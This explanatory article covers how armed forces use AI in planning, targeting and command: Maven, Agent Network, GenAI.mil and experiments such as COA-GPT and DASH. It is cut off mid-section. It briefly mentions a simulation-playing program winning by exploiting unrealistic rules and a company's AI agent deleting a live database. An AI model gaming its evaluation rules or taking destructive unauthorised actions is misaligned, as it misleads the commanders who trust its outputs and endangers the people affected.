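# Military use of AI in strategic planning and command, and researchers' ethical objections to contributing

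## What do military planning and command involve, and where does AI enter?

In military planning, a commander and staff turn an aim set by political leaders into orders for particular units. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of this work, to sort intelligence, draft and compare plans, and help prepare orders. They also use it to guide weapons. Some researchers refuse to contribute to such systems, while others think refusing is a mistake. Judging their dispute requires some knowledge of what a headquarters does and where software fits in.

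### Command, control and the levels of war

Command and control means the authority, people, procedures and communications by which a commander directs forces. In *AI in Military C2-Systems*, a survey from NATO's command and control centre of excellence, van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues report that scholars often criticise NATO's official definitions as circular and too focused on control. They also present a 1999 proposal by McCann and Pigeau, in which command is the "creative expression of human will" that a mission requires, while control consists of the structures and processes that command devises to manage risk. Under these definitions, software can take over much of control but none of command. But it takes evidence, which a definition can't supply, to establish whether a commander's will still shapes a plan when a machine has prepared most of it.

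Military writers divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, a state or an alliance sets its security objectives and commits resources to them, including armed forces. The operational level covers the campaigns that serve those objectives, and the tactical level covers individual battles and engagements. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) assigns each level its own headquarters. The North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, gives political direction, and the supreme headquarters in Europe coordinates the strategic plan. Joint force commands plan campaigns, and the component commands below them do the tactical planning.

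LeFever (2020), in *Levels of Failure*, dates the middle level's arrival in US Army doctrine to 1982, and argues that the three-level scheme now has to explain how battles serve national policy and does so badly. The scheme still helps to show that success in combat does not guarantee victory in the war, as the U.S. Marine Corps notes in *MCDP 1-2* (1997). In Vietnam, the usual example, territory meant little, so American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, writes that units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and that the counts, inflated or not, did not measure the Viet Cong's determination to go on. He cites Douglas Kinnard's *The War Managers*, in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Software that maximises a tactical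 number can go wrong in the same way and do so faster.

### A corps at a river

NATO and the US Army describe nearly the same planning process. An older US Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, lists seven steps: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action, analyzing them, comparing them, approving one, and producing orders. A course of action is a candidate plan that states which forces do what, where, when and in what order.

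In a hypothetical case, a corps, which is several divisions with tens of thousands of soldiers, receives an order to hold two bridges at a river town for five days so that another force can cross. It must be in position within 36 hours.

The staff begins with a timetable. When headquarters plan one after another, NATO advises each to use no more than a third of the available time to reach its decision, so that the units below can plan too. If the corps has 36 hours, it may use 12. Its divisions then have 24 hours and may use 8, which leaves the brigades 16 hours, of which they may use a little over 5. If software saves the corps staff six hours, the brigades have more time to look at the ground, unless the commander uses the saved time to move sooner.

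The staff must also read the order, its annexes, the relevant doctrine and reports from earlier operations. A large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, can search and summarise this material. GAMECHANGER, a search tool for US Department of Defense policies, does this kind of work. But small changes of wording can be dangerous. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military software by philosophers and engineers, warns that a language model may replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning. At the river, a summary that changed "hold the bridges" to "deny the bridges" could lead the corps to blow up bridges it was sent to protect.

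Mission analysis comes next. NATO has planners ask what follows from each important fact, then what to do about it. For example, if a bridge can bear only 40 tonnes, the corps's heavy tanks cannot use it, so the corps needs either engineers with a floating bridge or a plan that keeps the tanks on one bank. Where facts are missing, the staff makes assumptions, but it may not assume away the enemy's capabilities.

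Intelligence officers meanwhile estimate what the enemy will most likely do and what would be most dangerous. AI already helps them a lot. Image recognition programs, which learn from example pictures to pick out objects, can mark vehicles and bridging equipment in drone and satellite footage. Language programs transcribe, translate and summarize intercepted radio traffic. Platforms such as MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, and the Maven Smart System, used by the US military, combine many such data streams. All of these tools make mistakes. An image recognition program may label a farm trailer as a bridge carrier, and a language program trained on too little of the local dialect may flag a harmless expression as suspect.

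The staff can now develop courses of action. Say it has three: to dig in on the far bank, to defend from the near bank with a strong reserve, or to strike the enemy's artillery and bridging units before they arrive. NATO subjects each plan to five tests:

- Is it feasible with the time, space and resources at hand?
- Are the likely results worth the cost, including casualties and the effect on society?
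- Is it complete, and does it conform to doctrine?
- Does it differ enough from the other plans to offer a real choice?
- Does it accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance?

The staff must adjust or drop a plan that fails any of these tests. Language models can suggest plans, a use that van Rijn and colleagues expect to grow, and Gallitelli examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that does this. Optimisation helps with the first test. A program searches for the arrangement that minimises or maximises some quantity within fixed limits. For example, it might assign battalions to roads so that the last battalion arrives as early as possible without overloading a bridge. For the second test, a program can estimate casualties, but someone has to judge whether two bridges are worth them.

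Then the staff plays the plans through in a wargame, a simulated conflict in which players make decisions under set rules. For example, one team might send a division across a river. A second team, acting as the enemy, shells the bridges behind it, and the first team responds. Specialists assess the probable result, a referee decides the outcome, and the next round starts from there. NATO would ideally test each plan against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy action, but three plans would then take six games, which a corps with twelve hours available hardly has time to play.

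Software can play far more often. In reinforcement learning, a program plays a simulation millions of times and shifts towards the moves that scored well. The German project GhostPlay uses this method to simulate attacks by drone swarms and the response of air defences. Gamebreaker, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched in 2020, used AI to look for imbalances and exploitable rules in games, with commercial titles such as *StarCraft II* as testbeds. Wood and colleagues see the appeal of programs that find moves no person would have time to discover, but add that the results can be hard to explain or predict. A program that is good at exploiting rules may also win at the river because the simulation lets trucks refuel too quickly. Even a careful simulation leaves things out. Gallitelli quotes a 1988 US Congress publication, according to which nobody can quantify leadership, morale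 or tactical competence. NATO does not use wargames to validate or invalidate plans, and treats the results as pointers to risk and opportunity.

For the comparison, the staff measures the plans against criteria that the commander has chosen. NATO permits free text, single words, rankings or numbers. With numbers, a common method is to multiply each score by the weight of its criterion and add up the products. Here are two of the river plans with invented scores out of ten, where ten is best:

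| Plan | Time held (weight 0.5) | Own losses (weight 0.3) | Harm to the town (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far bank | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Near bank | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.1 |

The near bank wins. If the weights are changed to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the far bank wins by 6.7 to 6.1, even though the facts about the river are the same. A computer can do this simple arithmetic, but who set the weights and whether the commander knows what they are matter more. Van Rijn and colleagues distinguish three functions of AI in decision support: description, prediction and prescription. Software that produces a ranking like this one is prescriptive.

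The commander then decides whether to accept a plan, modify it, merge it with another or send the staff back for a new one. NATO expects the commander to base the choice on the staff's recommendations and his or her own estimate, experience and judgement, and to explain it, including the risks accepted. Software has no formal part in this step. Van Rijn and colleagues cite an earlier study from their centre that found that commanders want to keep the final decision, even though the technology for fully autonomous systems exists, mainly at the tactical level.

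Finally, the staff writes the orders, with a timetable that coordinates all the units' actions. Language models can draft and translate the orders, and optimisation software can schedule fuel and ammunition supplies. The staff keeps revising the plan once the fighting starts, so it soon repeats much of the cycle.

### Three kinds of system

Nearly all the software in the example consists of decision support systems, which gather information and propose assessments or options to a person who decides. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s, according to Wood and colleagues. Programmers used to write their rules by hand, but now machine learning derives patterns from data. Software that proposes targets also counts as decision support, as long as a person approves each attack.

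Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose the corps launches a missile that circles over the far bank until it detects a radar, then dives on it. A person chose the area and the type of target, but not the specific radar. Such weapons, including the Israeli Harpy, have existed for decades.

The military function of a general-purpose language model depends on what the user asks it to do. Ask Sage, a platform for US government employees, and iFinder, which the German armed forces use, help with searches, reports and other office work. A captain at the corps might use such a tool to write a fuel report, then use it for decision support by asking which river bank to defend.

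Wood and colleagues build their argument on differences like these. Because an objection to one type of system may not apply to another, they want critics, developers and regulators to name the system they mean and to avoid the bare word "AI" as far as possible. Bias based on people's appearance is a serious objection to facial recognition, such as the service Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine, but it has little bearing on a program that analyses radio traffic. Their concern about weapons with narrowly limited autonomy is mainly reliability, whereas they worry that people will hand over the judgement of who might live or die to tools that recommend targets.

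This is good advice, but an objection should name the use as well as the system. Wood and colleagues concede that an intelligence tool and a targeting tool can make the same mistake, and that the difference lies in what depends on the output. The farm trailer that was mistaken for a bridge carrier during mission analysis may later appear on a list of targets to shell.

It is also hard to tell from a method's name who will use it. Most of the methods at the river are dual use, which means the same research or product serves both civilian and military purposes. Hospitals also use decision support systems, and air forces predict when aircraft parts will fail with techniques that civil aviation adopted first. Wood and colleagues borrow the writer Paul Scharre's comparison of AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which are general technologies with many applications. Someone who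 improves a routing algorithm usually cannot tell from the algorithm whether it will be used to schedule deliveries of parcels or of artillery shells.

### How much of this is strategic?

Little of the work above is strategic planning in the strict sense, though people often use that term when they talk about military AI. The strategic questions in the river example are whether to fight this war at all, what outcome to accept, and whether the crossing matters enough to risk a corps. Governments and the highest headquarters dealt with those questions before the order arrived, and none of the software in the example helps to answer them.

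The systems that Wood and colleagues describe follow a similar pattern. Palantir says users can adapt MetaConstellation's alerts to operational and tactical needs, GhostPlay simulates tactical decisions, and GAMECHANGER finds policy documents. The survey is not exhaustive and secrecy hides part of the field, but on this evidence most fielded tools serve the operational and tactical levels or administrative work. NATO's 2026 planning doctrine discusses AI for data use and targeting support in an annex on future considerations. Work closer to strategy looks more experimental. For instance, NATO is trying out generative AI that invents diplomatic incidents for wargames, to test how allies react to political ambiguity.

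The levels describe who plans what, but a tactical decision can affect much more than the tactical level. If the corps shells the wrong street and kills several hundred people in the town, governments will be dealing with it by that evening.

A defender of decision support can argue that it is unobjectionable because a person still decides. The general at the river gives the order, answers for it, and can reject the software's ranking of the options. The defender can hold this view while accepting that the software may have selected the pictures and drafted the options, and that a tired staff may be too ready to accept what it proposes, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

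## How do the systems now in use work?

Most armed forces keep secret what their command software does, which makes it hard to judge how far the software shapes a decision before the commander sees it. The best-documented exception is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to bring AI to troops. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes the system in detail. The paper draws largely on Palantir's documents, official demonstrations and people who worked on the programme, so it is a better guide to what Maven can do than to how often it fails.

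### One target, six functions

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines such systems by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. As an example, suppose the corps at the river has Maven, and the enemy has hidden a convoy of bridging trucks in a wood on the far side.

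Ingesting means collecting many kinds of data and linking them in one store that stays up to date. For the corps, that data includes drone video, radar images, intercepted radio traffic, weather reports and the positions of its own units. In 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Analysts used to consult several unconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says they spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. His figures are an impression rather than a measurement, but they explain why users like the system.

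Maven uses this store to generate information for each user's job. Image recognition models find the trucks in the drone video and draw a yellow box around them, and an analyst confirms or corrects the identification. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft and artillery that could attack the convoy. In public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, which are easy to measure. CSIS notes that commanders also need to see where civilians are, but does not report whether the presence of civilians affects the ranking.

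Maven also lets users build their own displays and workflows, and a workflow can determine who checks what. One corps might require a lawyer to approve a target before the artillery receives it, while another might let both steps happen at once to save time. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, several headquarters under three- and four-star generals already hold briefings directly from Maven instead of preparing slides.

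Once a person approves the strike, Maven automatically prepares the order and sends it, with the target's details, to an artillery unit. Nobody has to retype the coordinates because Maven connects to the software that the US Army and Marine Corps use to control their guns. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* traces these links to 2020, when Maven first sent fire orders to a rocket launcher in a test. By 2023 Maven was generating artillery missions in real operations from Qatar, and in June 2025 it gained a link to the Army's software for planning flights.

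Finally, Maven shares its picture of the battlefield with other users, filtered by their role and security clearance. An allied brigade guarding one of the bridges might see the convoy on its map but not the secret source that revealed it. A language model helps staff apply the rules on what they may release to foreign partners.

Language models do more than this in Maven. Users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, build assistants for particular tasks, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency for satellite intelligence, said the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. The clearest public example is a 2023 Palantir demonstration of features that were then still planned, in which an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and receives several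 plans to choose from. Anthropic's model Claude supplied these functions until a dispute over contract terms led the Pentagon to order its removal. In 2026 DefenseScoop reported that officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October.

### From a poor first test to 100,000 users

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Soldiers and engineers then improved the system in 90-day cycles, each timed to fit a military exercise. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that when soldiers noticed, for example, that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they went to the developers, who adjusted it. At times soldiers switched an algorithm off instead.

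By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025, four times as many as a year earlier, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*. That month the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract by $795 million (DefenseScoop, 2025). By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. These commands direct American forces in a region, such as Europe, or in a field, such as cyber operations. Maven had more than 100,000 users in September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marines widened their licensing on 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). These user counts don't measure how much anyone relies on the software.

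Maven is also taking on new work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). His department is adding functions for supplies, unit readiness, budgets and simulation. One reason was the war with Iran. Maven helped the US strike thousands of targets, but the war showed that planners also needed a 90-day view of their munitions stocks. This expansion complicates matters for researchers who would work on logistics but not on targeting, because both may now run on the same platform and use the same data.

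### Did twenty people do the work of two thousand?

The best-known claim about Maven is that roughly 20 people used it to do targeting work that took more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She wrote that the XVIII Airborne Corps' targeting cell had matched the performance of the 2003 cell for urgent targets, a cell with a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

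Probasco gives no source for either number and does not say how she or the corps measured performance. The corps's results also come from exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell faced a real enemy and could kill civilians by mistake. It is also unclear what the 2,000 people did. If many of them were collecting and interpreting intelligence, part of their work may now happen outside the cell. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped build Maven, and some sent engineers to work beside the soldiers. Counting only the people in the cell leaves out these companies' staff and the government staff who produce the image recognition models.

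Later accounts add no independent evidence, since Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* cites the CSET report and CSIS quotes it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, while CSIS dates it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The claim supports the view that Maven saves a lot of labour, but it does not establish a hundredfold gain or show whether the smaller team chose its targets as carefully.

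Army leaders want to reach a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Planning a day of air strikes

The XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to direct artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco ask what similar software could do for the joint air tasking cycle, which US headquarters use to plan each day's flights. The cycle starts 72 hours before the flying day, a lead time that dates from the Vietnam War. A new cycle begins every day, so several run at once. The table follows the plan for a flying day that starts at 06:00 on Thursday.

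| Stage | Hours before flying | Example | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72–60 | Monday 06:00–18:00 | Outside the study |
| Choose targets | 60–36 | Monday 18:00–Tuesday 18:00 | Keep one current list for everyone |
| Match weapons to targets and allocate aircraft | 48–18 | Tuesday 06:00–Wednesday 12:00 | Gather data for the matching, compute the allocation |
| Write and send orders | 18–12 | Wednesday 12:00–18:00 | Fill in most of the details |
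| Fly the missions | 0 | Thursday 06:00–Friday 06:00 | Existing tools already help |
| Assess the results | During and after | From Thursday 06:00 | Existing tools already help |

Suppose the corps at the river finds the enemy's main bridging depot at 20:00 on Tuesday and asks for an air strike. Thursday's target list closed two hours earlier, so the depot goes on Friday's list, and the bombs fall 58 to 82 hours after the request. The air force keeps a few aircraft ready for unexpected targets, but not enough to strike dozens of them. One of the study's authors saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion, become frustrated by this kind of delay.

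Adding the depot to Thursday's plan would be hard because its parts depend on each other. The planners need an aircraft that can carry the right weapon, so they must take one from another mission. That aircraft may need escorts, jamming support and fuel from a tanker at a certain time and place. If the tanker moves, the other aircraft due to refuel from it need a new plan too. Few staffs can work through such changes by hand in the time available.

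Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare allocating aircraft to the scheduling problem that FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve every day, with bases as warehouses, aircraft as vans and bombs as parcels. They think software could produce an allocation in minutes. With human review, this step would take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. People would only need to review and approve the orders. They think experienced people would still have to choose the weapon for each target and plan the attack in detail, because software is unlikely to do this reliably.

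These forecasts concern a system that does not exist. The estimate of 12 to 18 hours comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, although the official timeline has hardly changed since. According to the study, software could speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours, but two of those steps overlap by 12 hours, so together they take up only 48. The study does not estimate how long the whole cycle would then take. The parcel comparison is also limited, because delivery vans do not come under fire and their destinations do not move. The basic argument is still sound, because allocation is a scheduling problem and computers are good at solving those.

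Software that gives planners one shared target list would also prevent errors caused by outdated copies. Planners now keep these lists in spreadsheets and slides, often in separate copies, because secrecy rules and poor connections prevent them from editing the same file. If planners move a building to the no-strike list because of new information, someone with yesterday's copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. However, a wrong entry in a shared list reaches everyone at once, and people who believe the system has already checked the data may stop checking it themselves.

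Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list other risks. People who leave mental work to software may think less critically. An image recognition model trained on images of European winters may miss tanks in a desert, and it can be wrong while reporting high confidence. Commanders who see a plan appear in minutes may also cut the staff and the time set aside for judgement. If the system fails, too few people may remain to plan by hand. The study recommends training, testing and narrow roles for language models, such as removing secret details from documents meant for allies. It also points out that staffs could use the time they save to examine plans more carefully, a choice the corps also faced when software saved it six hours.

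### Why data is the main obstacle

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider the programming easier than getting data about the military's own forces, because companies already run software of this kind at a similar scale. In one of their examples, a target requires four long-range missiles of a certain type. A squadron has two F-35 fighters that can carry two each, and two pilots are free. But pilots need a special qualification to use this missile, and unless the database records who has it, someone must call the squadron and ask.

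Such information often sits in a local spreadsheet, a notebook or somebody's head. Units tend to regard it as their own administrative data, and they worry that outsiders will misunderstand it or find mistakes. A similar system for supplying artillery would need Army ammunition reports, which are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. A Pentagon review called for common data standards twenty years ago. Since then the US military has become much better at sharing intelligence and unit positions, but has made little progress in sharing data on stocks, repairs and qualifications.

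Much of the work that would speed up air strikes is therefore ordinary database work. Someone who standardises pilots' training records may contribute as much to a faster air campaign as someone who improves an image recognition model, but may have less reason to notice that they are contributing to it.

### The January 2026 strategy and its agents

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, tried to break this resistance with a strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Anyone who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office must now justify the refusal within seven days. (In November the office became the Super Intelligence Office, Newsroom America reports.) Hegseth also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He writes that "the risks of not moving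 fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", by which he presumably means the risk that a model does something its users do not want. He gives no evidence for this ranking. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and on its effect on missions. Usage is much easier to measure than effect, so programme managers will have a reason to increase it whether or not it improves decisions.

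One of the strategy's seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop and test AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps on a user's behalf. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. In principle, the project therefore covers everything from operational planning to a single strike.

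The first product the Pentagon announced, in June 2026, focuses on targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the US commands for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America are partners. The department promises testing and oversight, and says the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously.

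By that description, Agent Network is decision support, not an autonomous weapon. But it does more than a program that marks trucks in a video an analyst has chosen to watch, because its agents select where to look and which findings to turn into options. A commander can reject every option presented but cannot easily judge what the agents left out. The department has not published results showing how often the options are sound.

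Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports several doubts about AI agents, including one from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argued in 2025 that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, the small unit of text it processes, and must therefore fail at tasks that require more. This is a weak objection to agents because an agent can write out many intermediate steps and hand calculations to ordinary software, so a limit per token does not set a limit for the whole task.

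The worry about supervision seems more serious to me than the mathematics would suggest.

A Defense Department security official told Defense One that many offices are starting to build their own AI agents. The official said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but also cites a company whose agent deleted a live database.

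### GenAI.mil

Most US military personnel are more likely to use AI through GenAI.mil, a web portal to commercial language models. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Almost 1.7 million had used it by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

The portal began with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, joined on 31 August 2026. Claude was due to join until the contract dispute. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, although the January strategy aims for AI use at every classification level. The Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents,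 and a person familiar with OpenAI's work also mentioned travel forms.

GenAI.mil has far more users than Maven, but it does not send orders to artillery. Its influence on planning is harder to trace, because an officer who asks a chatbot for help with a travel claim can also ask it to compare two supply routes, and the answer may enter a plan without a label showing its source.

### Ukraine, NATO and China

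Evidence about other armed forces is thinner. Ukraine's wartime system, Delta, is a shared digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites and other sources. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list it alongside Israel's Gospel and Lavender among the systems that militaries have adopted. They say that these systems all gather and sort intelligence to support decisions, usually about targets, but differ substantially. Their source on Delta is a 2024 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, whose title raises the question of whether Ukraine already has the kind of command network that the Pentagon wants. The Pentagon has been working since 2019 on a network to connect sensors and commanders across all its services and allies. According to CSIS, US government auditors found in April 2025 that it still had no framework to guide this work.

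NATO allies also use Maven, according to CSIS, and alliance members took part in one of the XVIII Airborne Corps's exercises with the system in 2023. NATO's work with generative AI for wargames is still experimental.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report only "experimentation" with decision support in China, at the strategic and tactical levels. *China's Military AI Wish List*, the 2026 study they cite, is by Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul. A wish list shows what the Chinese armed forces want, but not what their commanders already use. Their strategic ambition is still notable because so few documented systems elsewhere have a strategic purpose. Secrecy may hide fielded systems, but anyone arguing that the US must hurry because China is ahead would need evidence of them.

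## Can AI write sound battle plans?

A language model can draft a course of action in seconds, but checking whether it would work takes much longer. The published tests rely on computer games, simulators, scoring rules and officers' opinions. Their results depend heavily on how each test defines success and how the simulated enemy behaves.

### From mission text to orders

This line of research goes back to *COA-GPT* (2024), in which Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo plan an attack across a river. They put all the information the model needed in the prompt instead of retraining it.

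The first part of the prompt stays the same for every mission. It describes the model's role as a commander's assistant and lists the two orders the model may give a unit: move to a point and fight whatever is in the way, or attack a specific enemy unit. It includes a few lines of doctrine, such as the names of six forms of manoeuvre. The second part describes the mission. In the test, 16 units had to cross the river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model received the coordinates of the bridges and the type and position of every unit on both sides.

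The model returned a plan in a fixed format, with a name, a summary and one order for each unit. The summary had to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the alternatives, which are four of NATO's five tests. The model generated that explanation along with the plan, so someone still has to check whether it is true.

A person could then ask for changes. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich asked for the same two changes to every plan. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against enemy aviation. The second was to have the scout hold one bridge while the other ground units split up and attacked the enemy's two artillery units.

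Finally, a program turned the orders into moves in a modified version of *StarCraft II*. A plan gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Plans that few commanders would consider equal could therefore get the same score. For example, a plan that got eight units across, destroyed twelve enemy units and lost four friendly units would score 160, as would one that got ten across, destroyed twelve and lost six.

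Even without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT outscored earlier AI systems on average, including one that had practised in 112,000 simulated battles. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. The people who wrote the feedback deserve some of the credit, since their two instructions contained much of the tactics. COA-GPT's plans also lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier systems did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because the model gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the others could react throughout the battle.

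The test was also easier than a real crossing. The model had the position of every enemy unit, the enemy's ground forces defended fixed positions, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich list a more realistic enemy as future work.

### Planning against an enemy who reacts

Later designs are meant to catch unworkable orders before the battle and make the enemy harder to beat. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Zhengzhou University in China, divides the planning of an air raid among several agents. Pathfinder looks for routes that avoid air defences. Analyst estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration. Planner turns the routes into timed orders for bombers and fighters. Validator, a program with fixed rules, then checks the orders against hard limits such as ammunition. If an order breaks a limit, Planner receives a description of the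 error and repairs the plan.

This division of labour raised the success rate to 86 percent, from 72 percent for a single model that wrote the whole plan in one step. No language model controlled the enemy in those runs. Huang and colleagues also trained a small language model to control the enemy, predicting where the attackers would fly and directing the defence accordingly. Against that enemy, their system succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the next best planner, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone.

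The results depended heavily on the choice of enemy, so a simulated enemy that plays badly can make a weak plan look excellent. In the easier scenario, Gemini's plans succeeded 59 percent of the time with no language model on the enemy side and 48 percent against the specially trained one. When GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, ran the defence, the plans succeeded every time.

Huang and colleagues also had a language model and human experts rank seven plans without simulating them. The experts' ranking differed from the simulator's only in the order of the top two. The language model gave three of the seven plans the same rank as the simulator did, and it ranked fourth a plan that led to severe losses in simulation. Huang and colleagues conclude that expert judgement cannot fully replace simulation, although the experts nearly matched the simulator on these seven plans. The simulator's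 ranking is not definitive either, because its battles take place on a flat map and last at most 20 simulated seconds.

Planners can think about the enemy more generally by using game theory, which means treating a plan as one player's move and measuring how well it does against the opponent's best reply. Suppose the far-bank plan at the river succeeds nine times in ten against the attack the staff expects, but only four times in ten if the enemy first shells the bridges behind the defenders. The near-bank plan succeeds seven times in ten against the first attack and six times in ten against the second. A staff that tests only the expected attack will choose the far bank, even though the near bank is the better choice against an enemy who finds the best reply.

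*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) tested friendly plans against weaker and stronger enemy replies in 50 artificial scenarios. The same friendly plans won 92 percent of the time when the enemy replied with a single random plan, and 82 percent when the enemy drew eight plans and used the one with the highest score. This shows that a success rate means little unless we know how hard the enemy searched for a reply. It is not evidence of how well language models plan, because simple programs generated all the plans and a formula decided who won.

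Vidra and colleagues also let a group of agents propose friendly plans, criticise them and revise the best two. Revising the plans did not clearly make them harder to counter.

### The DASH experiments

The most widely reported comparison of people and software is a set of three trials called DASH, which the US Air Force ran in 2025. The participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In the second and third trials, six companies and a team of military programmers built tools on site and adjusted them in response to the battle managers' comments. The table combines official and press figures.

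| Trial | Task | People without AI | Software, or people using it | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Recommend actions against a target | No figures published | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH-2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some plans unworkable |
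| DASH-3 | Build a tactical plan around the chosen weapons | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable |

In the first trial, a US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Because the AI run came second, practice may account for some of the improvement.

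Accounts of DASH-2 differ on how much faster the software was than people. The figures in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used them to calculate that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, said it was 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The lower figure may include the time people spent using the tools, but neither account explains the difference. An airman told DefenseScoop that the task took his team about 10 minutes without AI, not 16.

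The accounts also differ in tone about mistakes. In the official report, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley says the software was about as accurate as people. The general stressed that some of the plans would not work, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. Both accounts can be true, because matching human accuracy is not much of an achievement if the 48 percent in DASH-3 is typical of people under this kind of pressure.

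### How many plans can people check?

Henley reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 proposals for roughly 20 problems in one hour of DASH-2. One company's proposals were about 70 percent valid, and a single fix to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. The number of bad proposals in an hour's output of 6,000 would be:

- 1,800 at 70 percent validity
- 600 at 90 percent
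- 180 at 97 percent

These rates come from different trials. The 97 percent figure is for the best tool in DASH-3, a trial with a harder task, and nobody has reported that this tool produced 6,000 plans an hour. The Air Force also doesn't say whether the company with 70 percent validity was one of the two that produced 6,000.

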